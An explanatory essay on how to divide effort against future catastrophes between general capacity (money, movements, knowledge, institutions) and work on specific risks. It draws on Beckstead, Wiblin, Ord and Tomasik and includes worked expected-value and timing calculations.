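# General capacity or specific risk reduction: how to divide effort against future catastrophes

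## What general capacity is and how it differs from work on one risk

A funder who wants to protect people from epidemics can pay for a vaccine against one virus. The same money could instead pay for laboratories, trained staff and the legal groundwork for emergency powers, which would help in any epidemic. The vaccine will probably save more lives per dollar if the next outbreak comes from that virus, but it may be useless if the outbreak comes from something else, whereas the laboratories will still be useful.

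The Pandemic Fund, an international fund for epidemic preparedness, finances general capacity. In February 2026 it announced grants of US$499.6 million to 20 projects. According to the fund's *2nd Progress Report Executive Summary* (2026), its grants have helped countries set up or upgrade 353 laboratories and strengthen more than 12,000 disease surveillance systems. These figures measure what the money bought, but the number of lives it will save depends on future outbreaks, which is the usual difficulty in judging such work.

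General capacity means resources, skills, knowledge and institutions that people can use against many different dangers, including ones nobody has foreseen. Risk-specific work, which writers also call targeted, narrow or direct work, aims to reduce one identified danger. The difference is one of degree. A laboratory that can test for any pathogen is useful in many different epidemics but not against an asteroid. Money in a bank is more general, because it helps against almost any danger except a collapse of the banks.

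Much of the debate about how to divide effort between general capacity and specific risks concerns existential risk, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced for the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. The usual examples are engineered pandemics, nuclear war and misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend). Many people who put these risks first are longtermists, who hold that the effects of present actions on the very distant future matter most. But a health ministry with no view about the distant future has to make the same kind of choice.

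### Broad and targeted attempts

The standard version of the distinction comes from Beckstead's (2013) philosophy dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, which starts from what he called ripple effects. If a doctor cures a child's blindness, the child has a better life, but also grows up to do more work, and the parents have more time. Other people benefit from both, and the effects keep spreading for a long time. Broad attempts to shape the far future rely on ripple effects that nobody can foresee in detail, while targeted attempts aim at a specific effect or a fairly narrow class of effects. Beckstead put better education for talented young people near the broad end, stopping an asteroid near the targeted end, and teaching children to be good stewards of the future somewhere between them. He thought no one knew where on this spectrum the best opportunities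 lay.

In a July talk, *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future*, Beckstead (2013) drew the contrast a little differently, between work on specific pivotal challenges and work that improves humanity's capacity to deal with a broad range of challenges. This wording is closer to the subject here than the dissertation's. Curing blindness is broad in the dissertation's sense because its long-run effects spread in every direction, but it doesn't build anything for use in a disaster. Work on general capacity is the part of broad work that deliberately builds up something people can draw on later.

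### Causal paths and causal steps

Two years later Robert Wiblin, of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, complained that people were using "broad" and "narrow" for several things at once. He listed six of them in *What is a 'broad intervention' and what is a 'narrow intervention'?* (Wiblin, 2015). A plan can have a long or a short path to its effect, it can have many paths or few, and it can work in a wide range of future scenarios or only in one. It can have many or few weak steps, meaning steps that may well fail, and those steps can come early or late. Finally, it can start with few routes and then open out into many, or do the reverse.

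Cotton-Barratt (2015), in a comment on the post, named two of these dimensions. He called a plan direct or indirect depending on how long its path is, and narrow or broad depending on how many paths it has. EA Forum's *Broad vs. narrow interventions*, a reference entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, uses the same terms. It gives bed nets and the promotion of peace as examples that differ on both dimensions, and one example of each of the other two combinations.

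| | Few steps (direct) | Many steps (indirect) |
|---|---|---|
| **Few paths (narrow)** | Giving out bed nets to prevent deaths from malaria | Training for years to answer one technical question about AI safety |
| **Many paths (broad)** | Keeping a national food reserve | Promoting peace |

Bed nets save lives in one way, and it takes only a few steps. Someone distributes the net, a family hangs it, and it keeps mosquitoes off. Peace could lower existential risk in many ways, but each involves a long sequence of events. An AI researcher has to finish training, answer a question that matters and persuade developers to use the answer. A food reserve feeds people after a war, a volcanic eruption or a crop disease, and in each case a government only has to release and transport the grain.

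Whether an activity is broad or narrow depends on its goal. Wiblin listed the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets, among the broader options because he had in mind donors who hope that healthier people will strengthen society in general. Funding the same nets is narrow for a donor who only wants fewer deaths from malaria.

The two dimensions affect how likely a plan is to work. Suppose a plan needs five things to happen in turn, each with an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The whole plan then works about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). If three such plans run independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 70%. This is why Cotton-Barratt was particularly suspicious of plans that are both indirect and narrow, where one mistake anywhere in the chain can make the whole plan fail.

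Extra paths help less if they share a step. Wiblin gave the example of lobbying on education policy, where every later effect depends on first changing the law. If that change has an 80% chance, no number of later paths can raise the total above 80%. Extra paths also don't help if they lead to a bad outcome. A plan may have many ways of improving humanity's forecasting, but all of them would do harm if better forecasting turned out to be harmful. Wiblin thought that people who described their work as broad or robust usually ignored this. He also pointed out that a narrow plan can make up for its fragility if its effect is large enough when it works.

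He used "capacity building" for work that reduces risk in a wide range of scenarios, which is what general capacity means here. It differs from having many paths to reducing one risk. A campaign against one virus could combine a vaccine, a drug and better masks, yet much of that work would be useless against the next virus.

### Kinds of capacity and their lead times

General capacity falls roughly into four kinds: money, people and movements, knowledge and foresight, and institutions and resilience. These differ considerably in lead time, the time between starting work and its first useful result.

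Donors can use money they already hold within weeks or months, but it grows slowly if they invest it. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated that ordinary investment returns of a few percent a year after inflation would let a donor buy twice as much labour after two or three decades. Much of this debate draws on his account of when to do which kind of work.

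Training people and building movements takes years. A doctorate usually takes three to six. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) recalled that when he first met Allan Dafoe, ten years earlier, Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, had more than 10,000 members 17 years after Ord and William MacAskill launched it. Those are the times to a mature result, and some benefit came much sooner, since the first members could donate at once. But Ord picked out successes, and many attempts to found a field or a movement fail. About three to ten years seems a fair working estimate for the first useful result.

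Knowledge and foresight cover forecasting, research into which dangers matter, and ways of spotting trouble early. A forecast on a well-defined question may be useful within weeks. Ord estimated that a book takes about five years to have an effect, including planning, writing, publication and a year or more for readers to take it up. Foundational research can easily take longer.

Institutions include health agencies, laws and arrangements between states. Resilience is a society's ability to absorb a shock, keep working and recover. Where a health system already exists, about three years is a reasonable guide to how long it takes to build up laboratories and the health workforce. The grants site fundsforNGOs lists the Pandemic Fund's current call as paying for three-year projects, and the Fund reported its first measurable outputs when most of its earliest projects were only midway. A new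 agency or a treaty will often take a decade.

### Expected value, marginal value and logarithmic returns

Nobody knows which disasters will come, so most writers compare options by expected value. They multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. A 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives has an expected value of 100 lives. The calculation also accounts for lead times. Ord put the chance that AI would transform the world within five years at about one in five, and concluded that a book with a five-year lead time keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. Someone who expects the change sooner would discount the book's value further.

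Expected value has a known weakness when the stakes are enormous, because a tiny probability of a vast benefit can outweigh a near-certain good. Beckstead spent two chapters on this problem and said he had no solution. Most arguments about general capacity involve larger probabilities, which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

Marginal value is the good that one more unit of money or labour does, given what people already spend. It usually falls as spending grows, because people take the easiest opportunities first. How fast it falls makes a large difference, and a common assumption is logarithmic returns, under which each doubling of total effort adds the same amount of benefit. If R is the total effort, B the benefit, and a and c are constants for the area in question, then

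B = a × ln(R) + c

and marginal value is a divided by R. Going from 1 unit of effort to 2 adds as much as going from 100 to 200. So in a field that already has 100 units, it takes another 100 to do what a single unit did at the start. One extra unit on top of the 100 adds only about a seventieth of that.

Cotton-Barratt argued that we should expect this pattern in any area with many separate problems, such as a research field. Suppose the problems range in difficulty over several orders of magnitude, with about as many that take 10 units of resources each as take 100 or 1,000. Suppose also that hard problems are no more valuable than easy ones. If people solve the easiest problems first, each tenfold step up in difficulty takes ten times the resources of the last and yields roughly the same benefit.

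In practice people do not know beforehand which problems are easy, so he also tried a version in which they work on all the problems at once. With 100 problems, each 5% harder than the one before, marginal value fell by a factor of about 1.4 between 1,000 and 2,000 units of effort, compared with 2 under the formula. With 200 problems, the factor was 1.9. Real data also offer some support. Cotton-Barratt noted that new drugs have reached the American market at a roughly steady rate while research spending has grown exponentially. Logarithmic returns would produce this pattern, though other causes may be at work.

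The formula is a rough guide. It can fail at the start of a field, where returns may be higher, and near the end, where they may be lower. Much of the work on existential risk is young enough for the first exception to matter. The formula also fails when one discovery is worth far more than all the others. And the argument concerns separate problems, whereas the parts of an institution may depend on one another. A laboratory can't run tests without staff, for example, so early spending on it may achieve very little until the other parts are in place.

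### Who has to choose

Two people who agree about all the risks can still be right to act differently. Beckstead limited his thesis to priorities for the world as a whole and warned that the best choice for an individual could vary much more.

A donor mostly adds to what others already spend, so marginal value is the right measure, and a donor can split a budget. Coefficient Giving, a large American grantmaker, has one fund for AI and another for biosecurity. It also runs a third, described in its *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities*, which pays for research, field-building and career support that cut across risks. That fund has made more than 250 grants worth over $400 million. It still focuses mainly on AI and biology, so it falls somewhere between general capacity and work on one risk.

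A government can spend enough to use up the best opportunities in an area, so the value of the first million is a poor guide to the value of the whole programme. It can also pass laws, which no donor can do. It has to prepare for floods and ordinary epidemics as well as threats of extinction.

A person choosing a career can't divide their effort as a funder can divide a budget, and has to allow for the time that training takes. In an interview, *Benjamin Todd on varieties of longtermism* (Koehler, Todd and colleagues, 2020), Todd, then head of 80,000 Hours, said that starting a doctorate would be pointless if the decisive moment were coming next year, but could well be worthwhile if it were a few decades off. Personal fit also matters. Someone who would be outstanding in psychology may do more good there than as a fairly good economist, even if economics is more useful on average. Todd also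 said that longtermists of every kind want some effort to go to each sort of work and disagree mainly about the shares.

There are five main positions on those shares. Some people would build general capacity first, because predictions about which danger will matter have a poor record. Ord (2014) divides the work by time, with capacity early and most direct work later, when people can see the danger more clearly. Others would work on particular risks now, because they believe the largest dangers are already in view, may arrive soon and receive very little money. Patient philanthropists would invest charitable funds now and spend a larger sum later. *The emerging school of patient longtermism* (Todd, 2020) describes their belief that the crucial moment for action probably lies in the future. Advocates of resilient public institutions would strengthen governments and public services so that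 they can keep working through almost any kind of shock.

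## The case for building general capacity first

People who favor building general capacity first usually start by pointing out how little earlier generations could have known about later problems. In the early 2010s, three writers illustrated this with an imaginary person from the past.

### Three people from the past

Beckstead's example is a person in 1500 who reads a novel about something like a telephone and decides to help humanity communicate quickly over long distances. This reader has no idea how such a device might work, so drafting designs would waste time. Beckstead thought the reader would do better to become a teacher, or to oppose political and religious threats to science, so that later people could invent the device and use it well. He applied this reasoning only if later generations want fast communication, they are far better at producing it, and there is no very effective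 way to work on it directly in 1500.

His example comes from a discussion of infinite value, not from a general argument for broad work. He asked whether someone who cares about any chance of an infinitely good outcome would have to behave very strangely. He thought such a person could plausibly do ordinary useful things and leave the search to better-equipped descendants.

In *Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World*, the essayist Brian Tomasik (2013) applied the same thought to charity in general. He imagined an altruist in 1800 who knew almost nothing of modern economics, physics, biology or psychology. If this person had tried to pick one concrete issue that would matter centuries later, they would almost certainly have failed. But they might have seen the value of peace, wisdom, philosophical reflection and institutions that benefit everyone, and promoting those may have been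 close to the best thing anyone could do. Tomasik doubted that people today could do much better at naming a specific issue more than a few decades ahead, though he added that anyone who could name one fairly precisely would have a great deal of leverage.

Gwern Branwen, another essayist, imagined someone in England in 1500 who decides that preventing the end of humanity is the most important task there is, and spends a lifetime studying the Devil and the Apocalypse. In a passage reproduced in the EA Forum's entry, Branwen called such research worthless unless it produced arguments for giving up the subject. The same person could have worked, invested or made discoveries, and so added a little to the growth that later paid for vaccines and space programmes. Branwen also modelled the choice in *Optimal existential risk reduction investment* (2014), and suggested that the best plan may be to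 raise spending on existential risk gradually as the world gets richer.

The philosopher J. J. C. Smart made the underlying point forty years earlier, in his half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), when he asked whether Jeremy Bentham or Karl Marx could have foreseen the atom bomb or automation. Smart was arguing against tyrants who cause misery now for the sake of a future utopia, and he thought it mad to make big sacrifices in the present for such an uncertain future. His argument counts against any very large sacrifice for the distant future, including one made to build general capacity.

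### What the examples assume

Together, the examples depend on five premises:

1. People today can't tell which specific problems will matter most in the distant future, or can't tell in enough detail to do useful work on them.
2. People closer to those problems will understand them better and have better tools.
3. Those later people will want to solve them.
4. Some things, such as education, peace and sound institutions, help with almost any problem, and they will last until people need them.
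5. The problems can wait for those later people.

If all five hold, it makes sense to help later people become more capable and leave the specific work to them. Beckstead's three conditions correspond roughly to the first three premises. Tomasik worried most about the third. He expected future people to be intelligent but thought they might not care about what we care about, so he wanted to promote wisdom and not just intelligence.

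The fifth premise is easy to miss because it is obviously true of the telephone, which someone can still invent in 1876 if nobody invents it in 1600. But later people can't make up for a failure to prevent human extinction. So for existential risks, the argument applies only to dangers that are far enough away for later people to deal with. Beckstead seems to have recognised this. In his July 2013 talk, which Tomasik summarised, he compared helping future people with helping a foreign country that no one has visited recently and whose people can't be reached. But he accepted that sometimes only the present generation can act, and gave climate change as an example. He thought this was less clearly true of risks from future technology.

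### Dangers that nobody has listed

General capacity may also help against dangers that nobody has foreseen. Two years before the Manhattan Project began, an article told readers not to worry about a self-sustaining chain reaction in uranium. A later commentary, *Don't Worry – It Can't Happen*, describes the article as an honest account of what was known at the time. A well-informed reader listing threats to civilisation that year could easily have left out nuclear weapons.

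A calculation with invented numbers shows how unlisted dangers affect the choice. Suppose one known danger has a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe this century, and the other known dangers add 2%. Spending a budget on the first danger would cut its risk by a tenth, or 0.3 percentage points. General capacity bought with the same money would have to cut every risk by 6% to do as well, since 6% of the 5-point total is 0.3 points. If unlisted dangers add another 1%, general capacity has to cut each risk by only 5%, and if they add 5%, by only 3%.

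This argument is strong if unlisted dangers make up a large share of the total, but nobody can measure that share. The calculation also assumes that general capacity works as well against unlisted dangers as against familiar ones, which is more plausible for money and well-run governments than for laboratories.

Besides unlisted dangers, Tomasik worried about undiscovered facts and arguments that would change our view of whether a piece of work does any good. Buhler (2025), in *A summary of Tomasik's Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World*, restates the conclusion that we can't simply assume these will cancel out. In Tomasik's illustration, a boy called Andrew sees people giving blood and scores the idea at −1 because he dislikes the needles. He then learns that donations save lives (+3). Later he comes to believe that longer human lives damage nature (−5) and that human activity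 kills wild animals (−2). He then decides that wild animals suffer so much anyway that it is better to have fewer of them, and therefore more people (+10). Finally, he notices that giving blood takes time (−1). His running total goes from −1 to 2, −3, −5, 5 and 4, so he changes his mind three times.

Andrew's five discoveries average +1, but the standard error, which measures how far chance could throw off such an average, is 2.6. He therefore has little idea whether the next discovery will be positive or negative. He could be more confident if nearly all his discoveries had pointed the same way, as they would for someone deciding whether to start fights with strangers. Tomasik therefore looked for robust work, where the known considerations are mostly favourable. He denied that this was mere caution. He thought that actions on many concrete issues are about as likely to do harm as good,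 so their expected value is close to zero, and that robust work offers a better chance of achieving anything.

This is a good reason to prefer some kinds of general capacity, but it doesn't favour all of them. Tomasik himself left economic growth and technology off his list because he wasn't sure whether speeding them up does more good than harm. (One friend, Magnus Vinding, also told him that new considerations may change the meaning of old ones, which makes the whole exercise very hard to model.)

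### Lasting improvements other than survival

Another argument for broad work comes from the reasoning that leads many people to work on existential risk. Bostrom argued that humanity's future could be so large that losing it would outweigh almost any other loss, so anyone acting for humanity as a whole should try above all to avoid an existential catastrophe. In *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, Beckstead (2013) replied that this conclusion is too narrow. If the future is so important because of its size, then anything that makes the whole future slightly better could be very important too.

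He used "trajectory" to mean the rough course of the world over time, including people's wealth and happiness and the state of their technology and culture. A trajectory change is a lasting shift in that course. Preventing extinction is the extreme case, and the writing of the US Constitution is a smaller one. The men who wrote it could easily have written a different one, and it is now hard to amend. Edison's invention of the light bulb sped up development but did little to change its direction, because someone else would have invented the bulb later.

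Making the whole future slightly better can be worth as much as slightly cutting the risk of an existential catastrophe. Let V be the value of the future without such a catastrophe, and p the probability of one. If a catastrophe would leave nothing of value, the expected value of the future is (1 − p)V. Cutting p by an amount d adds dV. Making the surviving future better by a fraction f adds f(1 − p)V. If p is 10%, making the whole future one millionth better is worth as much as cutting p by 0.9 in a million. But the improvement has to last, because one that fades after a thousand years adds almost nothing to a future of a billion years.

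Beckstead thought this favoured broad work because nobody can predict most trajectory changes. Nobody in Jesus's time could have foreseen his lasting influence, for example. People can study which existential risks are largest and what would reduce them, but there are far too many possible small improvements to study in the same way. Beckstead concluded that the worse we are at predicting something, the less our plans should depend on specific predictions about it. Better education, science, parenting and politics might produce many small improvements that no one could have planned.

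Bostrom replied in an email that Beckstead published with the post. He wrote that many trajectory changes already count as existential catastrophes because his definition includes getting permanently stuck in a radically worse state. He also suggested that many good enough civilisations might approach the best possible path over time, in which case small early differences would fade. He saw whether direct or indirect work reduces existential risk best as a separate question. Beckstead agreed that much depends on whether surviving civilisations converge. He argued that unless we can be highly confident that they do, the size of the future alone can't show that reducing existential risk comes first.

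Beckstead seems right about this, but his point supports broad work as a whole more than general capacity in particular. Better moral norms could permanently improve the future without helping anyone through a disaster, and a food reserve could save millions of people without much changing the long-term trajectory. The argument supports general capacity mainly where the same work does both, as better political institutions might. Beckstead didn't regard the matter as settled. He wrote that targeted plans often have many speculative steps, but that broad ones depend on guesses about how ordinary good work leads to lasting improvements. In his dissertation he still called reducing existential risk potentially the most attractive way to shape the far future, partly because it works even if we know very little about what that future will be like.

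### Benefits before any disaster

General capacity often does some good before any disaster happens. A laboratory built for epidemics can also diagnose ordinary infections, and a better school system helps its pupils even if there is never a war. By contrast, a vaccine for a virus that never spreads may help no one. Early benefits also let funders check whether a programme is working, and for a government they may be enough to justify the spending. Someone who accepts Beckstead's main thesis would care less about these benefits in themselves, because on that view the long-run effects are far larger, and more about whether near-term success is a sign of long-run success.

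Beckstead, Wiblin, Carl Shulman, Paul Christiano and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued about this in an August 2013 phone call, recorded in the *Flow Through Effects Conversation* (2013). They used "flow-through effects" to mean the indirect effects of doing good. They all thought these effects were important but disagreed about whether anyone could usefully study them.

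Christiano said that people understood very little about the long-run effects of reducing poverty or speeding up science, and that the subject deserved much more effort. Another participant suggested that GiveWell should ask how lower infant mortality changes a country over 50, 100 or 1,000 years, instead of refining its estimates of how many deaths bed nets prevent. Karnofsky agreed that the question was important but doubted that research would answer it. GiveWell had already looked at studies of how child mortality affects birth rates and found them too weak to settle the matter. Karnofsky never expected to trust a rough calculation about the distant future enough to drop a promising cause because of it. He preferred to find out which causes already had plenty of funders, because he could answer that question. Wiblin still wanted half a dozen people to research long-run effects for a couple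 of years, though he thought they would probably produce few concrete recommendations.

Karnofsky also had a positive reason for not worrying too much about the distant future. He thought humanity owes its present prospects largely to people who did something useful or creative extremely well, without thinking about the long run. He therefore expected work that helps people to have good effects nobody has thought of yet, and he wouldn't rule out such effects even from campaigns against factory farming. Others on the call thought these campaigns would have little long-run effect because they don't empower anyone who will shape the next century.

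Tomasik was much less optimistic about unforeseen effects. He gave the example of seat belts, which save lives but also mean that more people are alive to eat chickens, and then added further effects, each of which reversed the verdict. Near-term benefits are a reasonable guide to long-run ones if Karnofsky is right, but a poor guide if Tomasik is. The historical record gives Karnofsky some support, because people's lives have improved enormously since the Industrial Revolution. But for most of that time nobody had a technology that could destroy civilisation, so the record is a weaker guide to the effects of progress now that several such technologies exist.

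The people on the call also had no agreed measure of progress. Shulman said there were at least a dozen plausible ones, including total income and the logarithm of income. An extra $1,000 adds the same amount to total income whoever gets it, but on the logarithmic measure, an extra $1,000 for someone who earns $1,000 a year counts as much as an extra $100,000 for someone who earns $100,000. The choice of measure could also affect safety. Shulman pointed out that countries with higher income per person tend to have fewer wars and better institutions, whereas a large, poor country may be able to afford nuclear weapons while remaining unstable.

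Beckstead and Tomasik had a similar disagreement about what to build. In his July talk Beckstead proposed improving coordination, people's individual capabilities, their motives and their access to information. Tomasik agreed about coordination and motives but had doubts about capabilities and information, because more capable and better-informed people may create both new dangers and new remedies faster.

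### How well the historical examples hold up

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord answered the historical examples. According to the EA Forum's summary, he argued that comparisons with earlier centuries may mislead us because most existential risk now comes from technologies developed only since about the mid-twentieth century. The student of the Apocalypse had no such technology to make safe, but someone today can work on nuclear weapons or laboratory security, so targeted work should achieve much more now than in 1500. Ord also argued that targeted work is far more neglected, which is a separate reason to favour it.

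In a talk on long-term effects, Wiblin (2016) raised a related problem with the "better position hypothesis", the view that richer, healthier and better-educated people will be better placed to face whatever comes. He found it compelling for natural dangers such as supervolcanoes and asteroids. But he thought human-made risk was probably 10 or 100 times larger, and greater human power can make this risk worse as well as better. Soviet industrialisation, for instance, helped millions of people out of poverty but also helped Stalin get nuclear weapons. Wiblin still favoured some general work, particularly on peace and collective wisdom, alongside targeted work on AI and biotechnology.

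Smart's 1973 essay offers some evidence about how far ahead people can foresee dangers. Soon after remarking that no one can foresee the technology of the next century, Smart discussed a nuclear war that might destroy the human race, deadly microbes from other planets, changes to human genes, and machines that could design machines more intelligent than themselves. Nuclear war and AI are now among the usual examples of existential risk. So the first premise looks too strong if it means that nobody can name a danger fifty years ahead. It is more plausible if it means that nobody can tell that early which work would reduce the danger. Someone who read Smart's essay in 1973 and wanted to make intelligent machines safe would have had little idea what kind of machine to study.

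The examples also benefit from hindsight. We know that telephones were possible and that studying the Devil achieved nothing. In each story the targeted option fails, while the broad option is partly credited with centuries of progress. A fairer test would include targeted work that succeeded and broad work that didn't. By 1800 Edward Jenner had tested his smallpox vaccine, and campaigners in Britain were trying to abolish the slave trade. An altruist who joined either effort would have worked on a concrete issue, with effects that still matter. Other people founded peace societies in New York and London in 1815 and 1816. They were right that peace was important, but that doesn't show that their work made war any less likely, and two world wars followed in the next century.

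Smallpox eradication is probably the strongest counterexample. The World Health Organization stepped up its campaign in 1967, and ten years later doctors recorded the last natural case of a disease that had killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century. It is hard to think of a general health programme that has done more good for the money than this campaign against a single disease. But the campaign also needed health workers, laboratories, an international agency and cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union, all of which existed for other reasons too. Smallpox was also a familiar disease with an effective vaccine. The campaign shows how much targeted work can achieve against a danger that people understand, but it is weak evidence about dangers that are remote or unknown.

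For dangers that are several decades away or that nobody has identified, choosing specific work now is usually a poor bet. General capacity is a better one if it lasts and later people use it well. But the historical examples give no reason to build general capacity first against a danger that is already visible, may come within a few years and has known remedies. The strength of the case for building it first therefore depends largely on how much of the total risk is still remote or unknown.

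## The case for building capacity early and doing direct work late

In a 2014 essay, Ord argued that the choice between general capacity and direct work depends on how far off the danger is. He expected work on existential risk to continue for decades, and argued that an hour of it can be worth many times more in one decade than in another. Research on a specific danger is usually better done later, while work that improves a community's direction, skills or size is usually better done early. He therefore advised people to put more of their effort into building the community in these ways over the following ten years, and to leave more of the research on specific risks for later decades.

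The advice rests on five effects. Nearsightedness is a reason to wait. The other four, course setting, self-improvement, growth and serial depth, are reasons to start early, although serial depth supports early research rather than early capacity building.

### Nearsightedness

The further off a danger is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take, how likely it is and which measures would reduce it. Ord gave the example of someone who thinks AI is the largest existential risk and spends ten years on ways to make self-improving AI safer. She may then learn that another risk or another part of AI was more pressing, that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that she should have worked on regulation. Ord thought her mistake was to depend on luck when she could have waited until she knew more, and he didn't blame her for failing to predict any of this.

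When a danger is already close, nearsightedness instead favours direct work, because people can aim that work better, according to the EA Forum's short reference entry *Timing of existential risk mitigation*. Beckstead also accepted that sometimes only the present generation can act.

According to the entry, the same danger can also work in different ways at different times. If climate change does enormous damage within ten years, the cause will probably be some feedback that nobody foresaw rather than the slow build-up of warming from industrial emissions. Research on slow warming might do little against such a feedback. The argument for waiting fits asteroids poorly, because the chance of an impact is roughly the same in every decade, and a government that postpones asteroid defence for 20 years has no protection in the meantime.

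### Course setting and self-improvement

A community heading in the wrong direction wastes more effort the longer it continues, so it gains most by finding the mistake early. Ord's example is a movement that trains specialists to fight one existential risk when it should train people who could work on several. If it trained 20 specialists a year and noticed the mistake after two years, 40 people would have the wrong training. After ten years, 200 people would, many of them in jobs that depend on the old plan. Ord counted his own essay as course setting because he wrote it to change what other people worked on.

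Self-improvement means gaining abilities that last and need little upkeep. Someone who takes a degree at 22 can use it for four decades, compared with only one if they take it at 52. Ord also included better time management and political influence, and he applied the idea to organisations as well as people. He thought it particularly important to lower the risk that an organisation or movement collapses.

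Reducing an organisation's risk of collapse helps more if it is done early. For example, a hypothetical organisation with a 5% chance of collapsing each year has about a 28% chance of lasting 25 years. If its managers cut the yearly risk to 2% at the start, the chance of lasting 25 years rises to 60%. If they make the same cut after 15 years, it rises to only 38%, because the organisation will probably have collapsed by then.

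### Growth

Growth means using labour now to have more labour later. Fundraising can grow faster than invested money, but only for a few years, until the easy opportunities run out. Ord was most hopeful about movement building, in which new members bring in more members. He thought a movement could grow by more than 10% a year until most naturally interested people have joined, and that an early hour of movement building could well produce a hundred extra hours later.

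A hundredfold return is possible, but it takes about 25 years of growth at 20% a year, or 33 years at 15%, and few movements grow that fast for that long. Ord expected growth to level off and warned that a movement that grows too quickly may change its values or become more likely to collapse.

Because of this levelling off, an early hour of movement building has a compounding effect only while the movement is still far from its ceiling. In Ord's example, an organisation raises $10,000 a year and could raise $1 million a year after some improvement. If it would have made that improvement a year later anyway, the early work gains it $990,000 only once. Ord recommended treating such cases as self-improvement.

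### Serial depth

Some work has to be done in stages, one after another. Builders must finish the frame of one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next. Deep research may have the same structure, with each result depending on the last. A research programme with six two-year stages takes 12 years however many people join it, so a funder who waits until the danger is five years off will not get the result in time.

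This is the essay's main reason for starting direct research early for the sake of its results. Ord was less sure of it than of the other effects. He cited *The Mythical Man-Month*, Fred Brooks's book on why adding programmers doesn't speed up a late software project, as evidence that such limits are common. But he noted that examples from business usually involve delays of a couple of years at most. He couldn't say how many years of lead time research on existential risk needs, or whether the benefit of an early start outweighs the danger of working on the wrong problem.

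His uncertainty affects the overall conclusion a good deal. People can safely leave most of the necessary research until late if it has only two or three years of serial depth. If it has 20, they should start while the danger is still hard to see and accept that some of the work will be wasted.

### Why flexible resources suffer less

Someone who builds up money, influence or a group of capable people does not need to know yet which danger will matter most. A donor who saved money in 2014 can spend it in 2026 on AI, pandemics or a danger nobody had heard of in 2014. A civil servant who has earned the trust of ministers can use that trust to influence whichever bill turns out to be important. Advocates for the cause and the ability to earn a high income, which Ord also listed, can likewise go towards the final steps once people know what those steps are.

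Trained people are less flexible than money. A statistician or an experienced manager can move from one risk to another within months, but a virologist would need years to become an AI researcher. Ord's reasoning therefore favours general training early and specialist training later. He suggested that career advice might likewise shift from movement building and course setting to gathering flexible resources, and then to specialist technical work.

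Nearsightedness somewhat affects even money, because a donor who saves for 20 years assumes that there will be useful people to pay when the time comes. This is a reason to build several kinds of flexible resource together, since money and trained people may each achieve little without the other.

### How large the effects are, and what Ord allowed

Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done now was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, and that work on growth or course setting could produce ten times as much value. If both figures are relative to an hour of well-timed research, an hour of early work on growth is worth at least a hundred hours of early research. Both figures were guesses, and he gave no data for them.

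We can check the estimate for research against the example of the person who worked on self-improving AI. Ord listed four things that could go wrong for her. If they are independent and any one of them would make her work worthless, each would need a 44% chance of happening for her work to have a one-in-ten chance of keeping its value. A figure of 44% seems reasonable for a danger 30 years away but too pessimistic for one five years away. The four problems would often remove only part of the work's value, so a tenth looks somewhat low.

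Ord allowed several exceptions. Some early research may be needed to find out whether a risk is real and which parts of it matter. Early results can also give a subject enough academic standing to attract mainstream researchers, who then do far more work than the founders could. Research also helps with fundraising and recruitment, since it is very hard to keep a movement going on abstractions alone. In each case, he argued, the reason to do the research early is that it helps with course setting, self-improvement or growth.

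A reader of Ord's essay made this point in 2014, writing that doing interesting research attracts people who want to do research, rather than the talkers attracted by talk alone. The reader also thought that trying something concrete teaches lessons that planning can't, and that a brilliant AI researcher should do AI research whatever the general rule. The reader also worried that a movement might dissolve before it uses what it has saved, which is a serious concern for anyone who plans to act late.

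These exceptions make Ord's view much less strict than the slogan "capacity first". Nearly all good research teaches something or attracts people to the field, so in practice his view mainly affects which research to do early. Someone who follows Ord would favour a six-month study of whether a danger is credible, or a paper that gets other scientists interested, over a ten-year technical project whose value depends on one guess about the future.

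### A worked comparison

An example with invented numbers shows how the best division of effort depends on how far off the danger is. One unit is the value of an hour of direct work done just as the danger arrives.

Suppose direct work loses half its relevance for every eight years it is done early, so an hour done t years before the danger is worth 0.5^(t/8). Suppose also that an hour spent on growth yields nothing for the first three years. After three years it yields one hour of later direct work, and this rises by 15% a year, so the yield is 1.15^(t−3) hours, up to a ceiling of ten. The people this growth brings in do their direct work just before the danger, when they can see it clearly.

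| Years until the danger | One hour of direct work now | One hour of growth work now |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.84 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.42 | 2.7 |
| 25 | 0.11 | 10 |

Direct work is better if the danger is two years off, but growth is better if it is three or more years off, which is when growth work first yields anything. At 25 years, growth is ahead by a factor of almost 90, close to the gap that Ord's guesses imply.

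Three years is optimistic, because the example assumes that growth work always succeeds. If half of attempts succeed, growth work is better than direct work only for dangers more than about five years away. If one in ten succeeds, that threshold rises to about 12 years, so direct work is better for a danger ten years away (0.42 versus 0.27). The threshold depends less on how quickly direct work loses relevance. With one success in ten, doubling the half-life of that relevance from eight years to 16 raises the threshold only from about 12 years to about 15.

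The timing of the flip also depends on serial depth. If the new people have to do their work five years before the danger arrives, because the later stages of the project take that long, the flip comes at eight years if growth always succeeds and at 17 if it succeeds one time in ten. So the conclusion is secure for very near and very distant dangers, but for a danger about ten years off it depends on facts that hardly anyone has measured.

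People rarely know the date either. Suppose the danger will come in either two years or 25. With the numbers in the table, growth has the higher expected value if the chance of the later date is more than about 8%. With one success in ten, that threshold rises to about 49%. Both figures depend on an hour of work being equally valuable whether ten people or ten thousand are already on the problem. Cotton-Barratt's reply to Ord relies on an hour being worth more when few people are working on the problem, as will be the case if the danger comes early.

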